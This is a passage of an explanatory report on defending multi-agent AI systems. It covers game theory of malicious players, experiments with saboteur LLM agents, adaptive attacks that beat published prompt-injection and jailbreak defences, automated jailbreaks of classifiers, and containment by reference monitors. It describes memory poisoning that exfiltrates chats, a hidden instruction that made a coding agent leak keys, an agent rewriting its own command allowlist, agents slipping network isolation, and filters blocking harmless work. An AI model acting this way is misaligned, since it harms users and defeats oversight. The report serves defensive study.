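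| All six contribute | 36 | 36 |
| The sixth contributes nothing | 30 | 50 |
| Nobody contributes | 20 | 20 |

If the honest agents threaten to stop contributing, a selfish agent has a good reason to contribute, because its payoff would otherwise fall from 50 tokens to 20. An agent that wants to hurt the others would welcome the threat, because each of them loses 6 tokens when it refuses to contribute and would lose another 10 when they stop too.

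A group can do better with punishments that affect only the culprit, and the game let agents vote on penalties. But *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* describes an example in which this didn't deter even a selfish player. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.7, instructed to maximise its own tokens by promising a lot and giving less, broke its promises in all eight rounds.

Fudenberg and Maskin's short proof also assumes that players break the agreement one at a time. If several break it at once, the others ignore the breach. That is enough for a Nash equilibrium, but an attacker who controls two accounts can use both to break the agreement at the same time.

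### Players who leave the table

Halpern uses a bargaining game to show how fragile an equilibrium can be. If all the agents stay at the table, each gets 2. Any agent that leaves gets 1, and those who stay then get 0. Everyone staying is a Nash equilibrium, and no group can gain by leaving together, because each member would get 1 instead of 2. But if a single agent leaves, it loses only 1, while each of the others loses 2.

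The leaver could also be an agent that has crashed. Suppose each agent leaves by accident with the same small probability, independently of the others. Staying is then better on average only if that probability is below about 7.4% in a group of ten, or 0.7% in a group of 100.

Halpern distinguishes two protections a set of strategies can offer. It is *k*-resilient if no coalition of up to *k* players can gain by deviating, and *t*-immune if no group of up to *t* players can make the others worse off by deviating. Staying at the table is *k*-resilient for every *k* but not even 1-immune.

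A set of strategies with both properties is called (*k*, *t*)-robust. The bargaining game does have a robust equilibrium, in which everybody leaves. Each agent then gets 1 whatever the others do, which is half of what it would get if everyone cooperated. The agents could do better only if the whole group acted together.

An ordinary Nash equilibrium is (1, 0)-robust, and Halpern notes that stronger kinds of robust equilibrium often don't exist. For example, suppose two companies each hold a password that could wreck the other's systems. A company that uses its password loses 1, and the other loses 10. Self-interested companies leave the passwords alone, but this isn't 1-immune, because a malicious company could use its password anyway. The only 1-immune arrangement is for both to use their passwords, since neither could then harm the other further. But each company would gain 1 by not using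 its password, so this isn't a Nash equilibrium. Since no agreement is both 1-immune and an equilibrium, the companies would do better to change their passwords.

### Replacing a trusted mediator

Players can sometimes get a robust equilibrium by using a mediator whom everyone trusts. In Halpern's example, a general must tell soldiers whether to attack or retreat, but some of the group, possibly including the general, may be traitors. The loyal soldiers must all make the same decision, and if the general is loyal, they must follow the order. This is easy with a mediator, because the general gives the order to the mediator, who passes it on to everyone.

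Without a mediator, one traitor can defeat a group of three, made up of a general and two soldiers. A soldier may hear "attack" from the general while the other soldier claims to have heard "retreat". One of them is lying, and the soldier can't tell which. Adding a third soldier lets the group withstand one traitor. Each soldier tells the others what the general said, then follows the majority of the three versions. If one soldier lies, the loyal soldiers still have two true versions and one false one. If the general lies, the soldiers all compare the same three versions and reach the same decision.

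Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2018), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, work out when a group of *n* players can replace a mediator by talking among themselves. They allow for up to *k* selfish players who may work together and up to *t* who may do anything. They suggest thinking of the latter as players whose aims nobody else knows. If the players can only send private messages, *n* > 3*k* + 3*t* is enough, and with fewer players there are mediators they can't replace. Other tools reduce the number needed:

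| What the players have | Condition | Fewest players if *k* = 1 and *t* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages only | *n* > 3*k* + 3*t* | 7 |
| Known payoffs and a punishment for deviating | *n* > 2*k* + 3*t* | 6 |
| A way to send everyone the same message | *n* > 2*k* + 2*t* | 5 |
| Cryptography | *n* > *k* + 3*t* | 5 |
| Cryptography and a trusted way to check signatures | *n* > *k* + *t* | 3 |

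In the last three cases, the players can only approximate the mediator, so someone may still gain a tiny amount by deviating. Punishment lowers the number of players needed for each selfish one from three to two, but doesn't change the number needed for each malicious one, as you would expect if malicious players don't fear it. Signatures help the most, but Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the players must then trust the system that issues them.

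These thresholds also assume that an attacker can't easily add players. Ten honest players using private messages can tolerate four malicious ones but not five, because the total must be more than three times the number of malicious players. An attacker who can open free accounts can add the fifth, so the group also needs reliable identities.

### How much damage can a few liars do?

*When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) measures the damage with the price of malice, which is how many times worse a system of self-interested players does once some are malicious. Its example is a game about computer viruses. Each player is a computer on a grid, connected to its immediate neighbours, and can pay 1 for protection or stay unprotected. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads to every unprotected one it can reach, and each infected player loses *L*.

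In a grid of 100 by 100 computers with *L* = 100, suppose every second column is protected, starting with the second. Protection costs 5,000 altogether. Each unprotected player is in an isolated column of 100, so it has a 1% chance of infection and an expected loss of 1. These losses add another 5,000, for a total of 10,000.

This is a Nash equilibrium. An unprotected player would give up 1 for protection and avoid an expected loss of 1, so it gains nothing by switching. A protected player that dropped its protection would usually connect two columns, creating a group of 201 and giving itself an expected loss of 2.01.

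Now suppose ten players falsely claim to be protected, one in each of the first ten protected columns. They connect 11 unprotected columns into a single group of 1,110 computers, counting the liars. Each of the 1,100 honest players in that group now has an expected loss of 11.1. If we leave out the liars' own costs, the total has three parts:

- 4,990 for honest players who pay for protection
- 12,210 for honest players in the connected columns
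- 3,900 for players in the other 39 unprotected columns

The new total is 21,100, so 0.1% of the players have more than doubled the cost. Nobody reacts, because everyone believes the claims and still expects to pay 1. The same calculation for other numbers of liars shows how quickly the damage grows:

| Liars | Columns they connect | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 10,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 10,201 |
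| 5 | 6 | 13,025 |
| 10 | 11 | 21,100 |
| 20 | 21 | 52,400 |
| 49 | 50 | 257,401 |

Liars do much more damage together than apart. If the ten had each connected a separate pair of columns, the total would have been only 12,010. The danger may also be greater than in the model, where the virus starts at random. An attacker who could choose the starting point would infect all 1,100 honest players in the connected columns, costing them 110,000.

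For *b* liars and *s* self-interested players, Moscibroda and colleagues prove that the price of malice is

Θ(1 + *b*²/*L* + *b*³/(*sL*))

as long as *b* is less than *L*/2 − 1. The symbol Θ means that the price grows in proportion to this expression, give or take a constant factor. With ten liars in our example, the expression is about 2, close to the actual ratio of 2.11. Once *b* reaches *L*/2 − 1, which is 49 here, the liars can connect all the unprotected columns, and the price is Θ(*L*). The formula assumes that the players don't suspect any liars.

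A planner who could give orders could instead protect every fifth row and every fifth column, which would leave the unprotected computers in separate blocks of 16 and bring the total cost to 4,624. Ten liars could connect 11 of these blocks, but that would raise the total by only 6%, to about 4,913. Independent players wouldn't keep to this plan, because a player between two blocks could drop its protection and face an expected loss of only 0.33, less than the price of protection. A company can impose small compartments on its own network, but separate companies would need some way to make each other pay for them.

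### The fear factor

Liars can do less harm if the others know about them. Suppose the players in our example know that there is one liar but not where it is, and each tries to minimise its own worst possible expected loss. An unprotected player in a column of 100 must now consider that a neighbour claiming to be protected may be the liar, and may connect it to a second column. That would double its expected loss to about 2, so it would rather protect itself.

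The players could respond by protecting two more computers in each unprotected column, one halfway down and one at the end. This leaves two separate stretches of 49 unprotected computers in each column. The liar can connect any two stretches, but the resulting group has only 99 computers, so even in the worst case an unprotected player's expected loss is just under 1. Almost no player would want to change this arrangement. Counting protection as well, the players' total loss is 7,549 with the liar present, which is less than the 10,000 they lost with no liar.

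Moscibroda and colleagues call this the fear factor. It is possible because self-interested players ignore the benefit to their neighbours and so protect themselves too little. Fear makes up for some of that shortfall. In our example, 100 more players claim protection, and the expected losses from infection fall by about half.

In this game, fear can reduce the total cost by at most a factor of 48/√π, or about 27, and the actual reduction may be smaller. If the players feared 100 liars, every honest player would buy protection and they would be back to paying 1 each. The benefit also depends on players knowing how many liars there could be, which real defenders rarely know. Moscibroda and colleagues expect the effect to weaken if players learn roughly where the liars are, because those who are far away can relax.

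### Saboteurs among language models

Several recent experiments have put a hostile or selfish agent into a group of cooperative ones. Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, used a simulation called GovSim. In each of up to 12 rounds, four agents discussed how much of a shared resource to use, then chose. In some runs one agent followed an uncooperative plan, such as taking as much as possible, making threats or lying about its intentions. Another model wrote the plan in advance and revised it after each round.

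The table shows how often the resource lasted all 12 rounds, and how many rounds it lasted on average when one agent was uncooperative:

| Model | All cooperative | One uncooperative | Average rounds with one uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 20% | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 0% | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | 0% | 3.5 |
| Mistral Large | 33% | 20% | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 0% | 2.0 |
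| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |

The two GPT models give the clearest evidence because their groups always succeeded without the uncooperative agent, while groups of several other models often failed even without it. Some of the fastest collapses came from open greed, and the resource lasted longer when the agent lied. Most of the plans were selfish rather than malicious. One aimed to take 145 units by using up the resource in seven rounds, compared with the 120 units each agent would have received if the whole group had cooperated throughout. A credible punishment might deter this sort of player, but Kulshreshtha and colleagues did not test any remedies.

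In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), eight honest agents had to settle on one number between 0 and 50, alongside one to four saboteurs whose only goal was to prevent agreement. The honest agents had no reason to prefer any particular number. Adding saboteurs made agreement less likely. The groups rarely accepted a wrong answer, but they often ran out of time before agreeing. That might be acceptable when agents are choosing a meeting time, but not when they are deciding how to respond to a break-in.

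Even groups with no saboteurs often failed to agree. In 600 runs with two versions of the Qwen3 model, only 41.6% reached a valid agreement. The larger model succeeded in 75.4% of runs when its instructions didn't mention saboteurs, but in only 59.1% when they said that some might be present.

This is the opposite of the fear factor. In the virus game, a frightened player can protect itself without anyone else's help, and its neighbours benefit too. Agents that need to agree must move towards each other's proposals, and suspicion probably makes them less willing to. Telling agents to watch for traitors may therefore make a group safer in one task but less able to work in another.

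### Can the group recover?

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested a simple fix in a similar game. They used 15 honest agents running on a small Llama model, with saboteurs that pushed for very high or very low numbers. With two saboteurs, each honest agent would ignore the two highest and two lowest proposals. This removes any saboteur's proposal that is higher or lower than every honest one, so the remaining proposals are within the honest agents' range.

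The researchers ran each version ten times, at three settings of the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are:

| Temperature | No saboteurs | Two saboteurs | Two saboteurs, extremes ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% agreed | 80% agreed | 100% agreed |
| 0.5 | 70% agreed | 10% agreed | 100% agreed |
| 0.7 | 90% agreed | 0% agreed | 100% agreed |

The exact rates are unreliable because there were so few runs. In other batches with two saboteurs and no filter, between 20% and 70% of groups agreed. But the filter worked in every run with two saboteurs. It also worked when the agents ignored six proposals at each end, even though there were at most four saboteurs, so a defender may need to know only the maximum number of saboteurs.

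The saboteurs didn't know about the filter, which was well suited to removing the extreme numbers they proposed. Anand and Pappas point out that a more sophisticated saboteur could evade it by proposing numbers within the honest range. Most real tasks also have no highest and lowest answers to discard, so a group of agents writing a program, for example, would need another way to tell which contributions to ignore.

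Another approach is to let a team drop a member that behaves badly. *Taming "Zombie" Agents* (2026) tested teams in which one agent at a time kept to its earlier judgement and ignored the other agents. Teams with a fixed structure lost the most accuracy. The paper's own system, which can deactivate an agent and bring it back if circumstances change, lost the least. Being able to bring agents back could also help a team that has wrongly excluded an honest one.

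Extra checking can help too. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers introduced errors into agents' answers. Performance fell by 5.5% in teams with a hierarchy, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures. When agents could challenge each other's answers and another agent reviewed them, the teams recovered up to 96.4% of the errors.

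A coordinator that can catch a subordinate's mistakes doesn't help when the harmful request goes to the coordinator itself. This happened in the browser tests by Hagag and colleagues, which may explain why teams with a central coordinator did badly there despite the good result for hierarchies.

Recovery also depends on what the group has lost. Agents that fail to agree on a number can try again with a better rule, but in the fishery the group has to stop a saboteur before the fish are gone.

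## Do defences survive attackers who adapt to them?

The saboteurs in Anand and Pappas's experiment did not know about the rule that defeated them. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. In tests against adaptive attackers, AI defences usually perform far worse than their designers reported.

### Why a fixed list of attacks misleads

Designers often test a defence by replaying a list of known attacks and counting how many succeed. If the defence stops 990 of 1,000 attacks, the attack success rate is 1%, but an attacker who discovers which ten work can use only those and succeed every time. The defender needs to know how well the best possible attack would do, but the test measures only the average over a list that may not include that attack.

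Public lists of attacks also go out of date. The listed attacks worked against earlier models, and designers have usually seen them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that many designers use known attacks to build a defence as well as to test it, so a good score may mean only that the defence fits the list. They add that defences that stop nearly every attack in public tests are often among the easiest to break with a new one.

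Even an accurate figure of 1% offers little protection against someone who keeps trying. If a defence blocks each attempt with probability 0.99, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes *n* attempts gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. The table compares this with a defence that blocks 99.9% of attempts:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if the defence blocks 99% | If it blocks 99.9% |
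|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |

If a defence lets through a tenth as many attempts, an attacker must try about ten times as often to succeed as often as before, which takes little effort when software makes the attempts.

Similar attacks tend to fail together, so repeated attempts help an attacker less than they would if each were independent. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent operating a computer screen. A single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, 30 would have made success almost certain, so some test tasks must have been much harder to attack than others. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding test, all 200 attempts failed.

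An attacker who learns from each failure does better than one who starts afresh each time. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) had a model attack either through separate attempts or by revising its attack after seeing each result, with the same number of tries either way. Revising worked better, especially when the model had many tries.

### Twelve defences that failed

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, attacked 12 published defences. Some of these aimed to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection. The attackers proposed candidate attacks, measured how close each came to working, kept the best and revised them. They did this in four ways:

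- A gradient method used the model's internal calculations to work out which changes to the text would help.
- A reinforcement learning method trained a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for the ones that worked.
- A search method had a language model rewrite the most promising attacks over many generations.
- More than 500 people took part in an online contest.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues give these results for their automated attacks:

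| Defence | What it does | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasises the user's request | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an instruction tuned to prevent harmful answers | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains an agent on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Uses a second model to detect attacks | above 90% |
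| PIGuard | Uses a second model to detect attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 76–95% |

The two prompting defences in the first row show the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks most clearly. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay special attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model does not lose track of the request. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Both remind the model what the user wants, so they offer little protection against an attack disguised as part of the user's task.

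MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs, since the action then probably came from the material the agent read rather than from the user. Keeping MELON's design secret helped, but the search method still beat it 76% of the time without knowing how it worked, compared with 95% with full knowledge.

On a selected group of tasks, the search method succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try each task and only one had to succeed. But a public AI service is in much the same position, since many people can attack it and only one has to succeed.

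The attackers in this study had large amounts of computing power, and in some tests they saw a detector's confidence score after each attempt. Many criminals would have neither. Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. Security researchers normally assume that an attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. Good encryption is secure even against such an attacker, because breaking it would take more computation than anyone can manage. A defence is not secure in this sense if a cluster of ordinary AI chips can defeat it in a day.

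The reply is right about what designers may claim, but the cost of an attack still matters in practice. A criminal who expects to make $500 from a small firm won't spend thousands of dollars on a new attack unless it also works on everyone else who uses the same filter. Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors as one part of a defence because they stop unsophisticated attackers. Google's scan of the web suggests that most people now planting instructions there are unsophisticated.

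Moving first is also a bigger disadvantage here than in von Neumann's theorem, because a designer who publishes one fixed defence lets the attacker study it.

### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

By 2022 the best programs for the board game Go were much stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat one of them, KataGo. The opponent played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns. It eventually won more than 97% of games, though it did not play Go well. It led KataGo into serious blunders, mostly by getting it to form a ring of stones, which the opponent captured because KataGo did not detect the danger in time. The same trick beat other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

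KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions like these. The improved program defended well against the original opponent. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new opponents against the improved versions. They also built their own defence. Over nine rounds, an attacker looked for new weaknesses and KataGo trained to remove them. The table shows how often the new opponents won. More search makes the program stronger, and 64 search steps per move is already enough for superhuman play.

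| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023, different attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, different attacker | 65,536 | 42% |

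The attackers used much less computing power than it took to train the programs they beat. The one that won 91% of its games used 6% as much as KataGo's training, and it found a new attack in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. The May 2024 version of KataGo had trained on positions from both of the attacks that beat its predecessor, but another variant of the ring attack still beat it.

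The final version of the nine-round defence lost only a few per cent of games to the attackers it had trained against. But a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% of its games against it, using less than 5% of the program's computing power. Tseng and colleagues also tried a different type of neural network, and the ring attack beat that too.

The defences did help, because the later attackers won less often when KataGo searched further ahead. But Go should have been an easy case, since the attacker can make only a limited number of moves and KataGo was already far better than any human. A beginner who has the ring explained in a few words can deal with all of its variants. KataGo had seen many examples and still learned to stop only particular versions.

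Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, the usual way of training such programs, in which they play against copies of themselves. A copy has the same weaknesses, so it never exploits them.

### Training a model against an attacker

The nine-round defence was an attempt to solve what mathematicians call a min-max problem. The model tries to minimise its loss, a number that is high when an attack works, while the attacker tries to maximise it:

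min<sub>*θ*</sub> E<sub>*x*</sub> [ max<sub>*a* ∈ *A*</sub> *L*(*θ*, *x*, *a*) ]

Here *θ* stands for the model's weights, *x* for a task, *a* for an attack from the set *A* of possible attacks, *L* for the loss, and *E* for the average over tasks. For each task, the attacker picks the attack that causes the largest loss. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the average of these losses.

To see the difference from ordinary training, compare two models and three attacks:

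| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model X** | 2% | 2% | 50% | 18% | 50% |
| **Model Y** | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A developer who trains on a fixed mixture of the three attacks will prefer model X, which fails less often on average. A developer who uses min-max training will prefer model Y, because an attacker who faces model X will use only the third attack.

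Suppose there is a fourth attack that succeeds against model Y 80% of the time, but the attacker used in training never finds it. The worst case measured in training is still 20%. If that attacker searches only a part *S* of all possible attacks *A*, the worst loss it finds in *S* can't be higher than the true worst loss in *A*, and may be much lower. Min-max training therefore accounts only for the attacks its attacker can find. Nasr and colleagues note the same limit in image recognition, where training against a fixed set of attacks soon failed. Searching for new attacks during training produced robustness, but only to the kinds of attack the search covered.

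Several teams have applied the idea to language models. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trained an attacker and a defender together, and reports that this improved safety 17.33% more than training the defender against a fixed attacker. But an attack that planned ahead over several messages still succeeded 66% of the time against one of the trained models.

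OpenAI did this on a much larger scale in 2026. Its attacking model, GPT-Red, used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Each round of training went as follows:

1. The system picked a task, a defending model and a place where the attacker could write, such as an email or one search result.
2. GPT-Red tried out attacks on the defender, then submitted one.
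3. The system rejected the attack if it broke the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider couldn't reach.
4. The defender carried on with the task. GPT-Red earned a reward if the attack worked, and the defender earned one for resisting it and finishing the job.
5. Training updated both models.

The defender had to complete its task because a model that refuses everything would be safe but useless. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker settled on a few tricks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained the attacker against many different defenders, which forced it to look for each one's weaknesses. This partly answers the concern about self-play in Go, since the defenders were not all copies of one program.

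GPT-Red found more successful attacks than human contestants had on the same tasks in a 2025 prompt-injection contest. It also manipulated an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

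OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On one hard family of attacks, the share that the model resisted was 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which had not trained against such an attacker. Other results depended heavily on the test:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Replaying people's attacks from the 2025 contest | 0% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red on the same kind of task | below 4% |
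| GPT-Red's strongest attacks and kinds of task left out of training | between 11% and just under 50% |

The first row uses a fixed list of attacks, so its perfect score is weak evidence about new ones. The second is better evidence because GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6, though OpenAI had trained GPT-Red only on models up to GPT-5.5. In Go, the defence failed when researchers trained a new attacker against the finished program. Wallace and colleagues do not report an equivalent test.

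GPT-Red was also trained less on images, multi-turn conversations and requests for forbidden content. In each task it could change only a single item, such as a search result, or a small set of files, so the training didn't cover an attacker who controls many pages at once. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may think of situations and kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not generate.

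### How often prompt injection works in 2026

The best independent evidence comes from public contests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 139 for an even chance of success against Claude Opus 4.5 and about eight against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some general strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies.

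Newer models do better. Anthropic's published comparison uses 1,130 attacks from Gray Swan in 28 scenarios. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* give the following figures:

| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
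| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate after 15 would be about 3%, and the real figure is slightly lower. Anthropic was comparing its own models with a competitor's, and the test replays attacks that people have already found. An attacker who worked specifically on Opus 5 might succeed more often. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is a reason for caution about such lists, since GPT-5.6 resisted every attack on OpenAI's list.

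How often attacks succeed depends on the setting as well as the model. In a web browser, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time, compared with 0.93% for Sonnet 5, which had done worse on Gray Swan's attacks. When Anthropic added one safeguard that scans what the model reads and another that checks risky actions, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. This is the strongest result of the group, but it doesn't rule out successful attacks. If attacks could succeed in 2.3% of such scenarios, a test of 129 would still find none about one time in twenty.

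A model that gets better at resisting one kind of attack may not get better at resisting another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test. But according to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), the model got worse at resisting instructions hidden in text that users paste in. According to OpenAI's October figures, cited in Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of attacks sent directly by a user but 97.13% of those hidden in outside material. The second figure matters more for an agent that reads strangers' emails.

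These are among the best models available, and many companies use older or cheaper ones. *INFUSE* (2026), an independent test published in October, covered a wider range of models without added defences and found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average. The attacks also disrupted the agents' work. GPT-4o-mini, for example, completed 77.5% of its tasks when it was not under attack and 62.6% when it was.

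Repeated contests can keep a test from becoming outdated. Gray Swan has held six since late 2025, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and now offers large prizes for attacks on complete agent products, including the software around the model.

### Filters that people couldn't beat, and a program that did

Developers also put filters around a model to catch jailbreaks that the model itself fails to refuse. Anthropic's are called constitutional classifiers, after a written "constitution" that lists which content to allow and which to block. As *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains, Anthropic uses these rules to generate training examples for two filters. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

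*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got round this design by scattering a request through harmless text or by having the model disguise its answer. But Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 49% under one such attack and to 32.3% under another. A model that makes so many mistakes is less useful to an attacker who wants help with a weapon.

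Anthropic's newer system judges each answer together with the question. A very cheap classifier reads the guarded model's internal signals in every conversation and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as high-risk if it got at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer on more than five of them:

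| System | Relative cost | Attempts | High-risk attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier filters | 100 | 695,000 | 13 |
| Question and answer together | 150 | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 |
| Final system | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 |

The final system uses far less computing power, and it refused only 0.05% of real users' requests in a month-long trial. The evidence that it is harder to beat is weaker. Testers found one high-risk attack in 198,000 attempts. If the system were no better than the earlier filters, they would have found about 3.7 on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Still, in about 1,700 hours of work, no attack got the system to answer all eight questions in the required detail.

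In February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, a team led by Britain's AI Security Institute, reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* what they believe is the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against constitutional classifiers. A universal jailbreak is a method that works on most questions in a subject. In May, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested the attack on three Claude models with 25 harmful biology requests. The attack evaded Anthropic's latest deployed classifier 92 to 100% of the time, and the models lost less than 5% of their ability, so the attacker no longer had to accept a much worse answer.

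The long human tests were still useful because they showed that people rarely get through by hand, but they could not show what a well-resourced attacker with better tools would do. However, an attacker who improves by trial and error will usually trigger the filter many times before succeeding, so a company that watches for accounts with many blocked requests has a chance to stop the attack.

Developers have changed their safeguards since then. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, before the company's other filters apply. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5, it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of the model. It had also temporarily set the filters to block more than usual, as a margin of safety.

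That margin also affects honest users. In June, Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Fable 5's safeguards acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests. By November, the company had cut the number of blocks by about 55% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, as Anthropic says, many of the earlier blocks stopped harmless work.

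## Can a system stay safe when the model inside it is fooled?

Training and filters make a model harder to fool, but attackers who adapt still sometimes succeed. Security engineers therefore plan for the case where the model has already been fooled. They treat it as a component that could act against the system at any moment, and use ordinary software outside it to limit what it can do.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, compares the model to a program running on a computer. An operating system checks each request a program makes to open a file or use the network against a set of rules, and blocks what the rules don't allow. It doesn't need to determine whether the program is malicious. In an agent, a small piece of trusted software called a reference monitor would sit between the model and its tools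 and check the model's requests in the same way. The check works the same whether the model has read a planted instruction, carries a backdoor or has made a mistake.

### Five principles and the attacks that broke them

The paper takes five principles from older work on computer security:

- **Least privilege:** each part of a system has only the permissions its task requires.
- **Tamper resistance:** the agent can't change the software or the rules that restrain it.
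- **Complete mediation:** every action goes through the check, with no way round it.
- **Secure information flow:** the system controls where information goes after somebody has legitimately read it.
- **Human weak link:** the design allows for people who approve things without reading them or get the settings wrong.

It then applies them to eleven attacks on real products. One, SpAIware, exploited the memory where ChatGPT's Mac app stored facts about its user. An instruction planted in a web page or document could be saved to that memory, and the app would then send all the user's later conversations to the attacker. Tamper resistance would have kept a stranger's text out of the memory, and even if the memory had been corrupted, control of information flow would have stopped the app from sending the conversations out.

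Claude Code asked its user to approve many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not one common network command. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and leak them through that command. Least privilege would have restricted the agent's use of such commands. In a third case, the coding agent Amp could edit its own settings file, including the list of commands it could run without approval, so an attacker only had to get the agent to add commands to the list. Storing the settings where the agent can't write to them fixes this.

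All eleven attacks broke the principle of secure information flow. But a broken principle is easy to name afterwards, and the paper does not test whether a rule strict enough to stop each attack would have left the product useful. Ten of the eleven come from demonstrations published by one security researcher, J. Rehberger, so they show what is possible rather than what criminals usually do.

Some people object that a capable agent will find a hole in whatever contains it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Those agents had no direct route to the internet, but their shared package store could make outside requests for them. The paper calls this a failure of complete mediation, not proof that containment can't work. That is fair but only partly reassuring, because the Teams service that carried data out in EchoLeak was a similar gap, and agents are getting better at looking for such gaps.

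Writing the rules is harder. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. An agent's job changes with every request, so somebody has to turn each one, such as "sort out my trip to Lisbon", into exact permissions. If a language model does this, the attacker can try to fool that model instead.

### An email task under CaMeL

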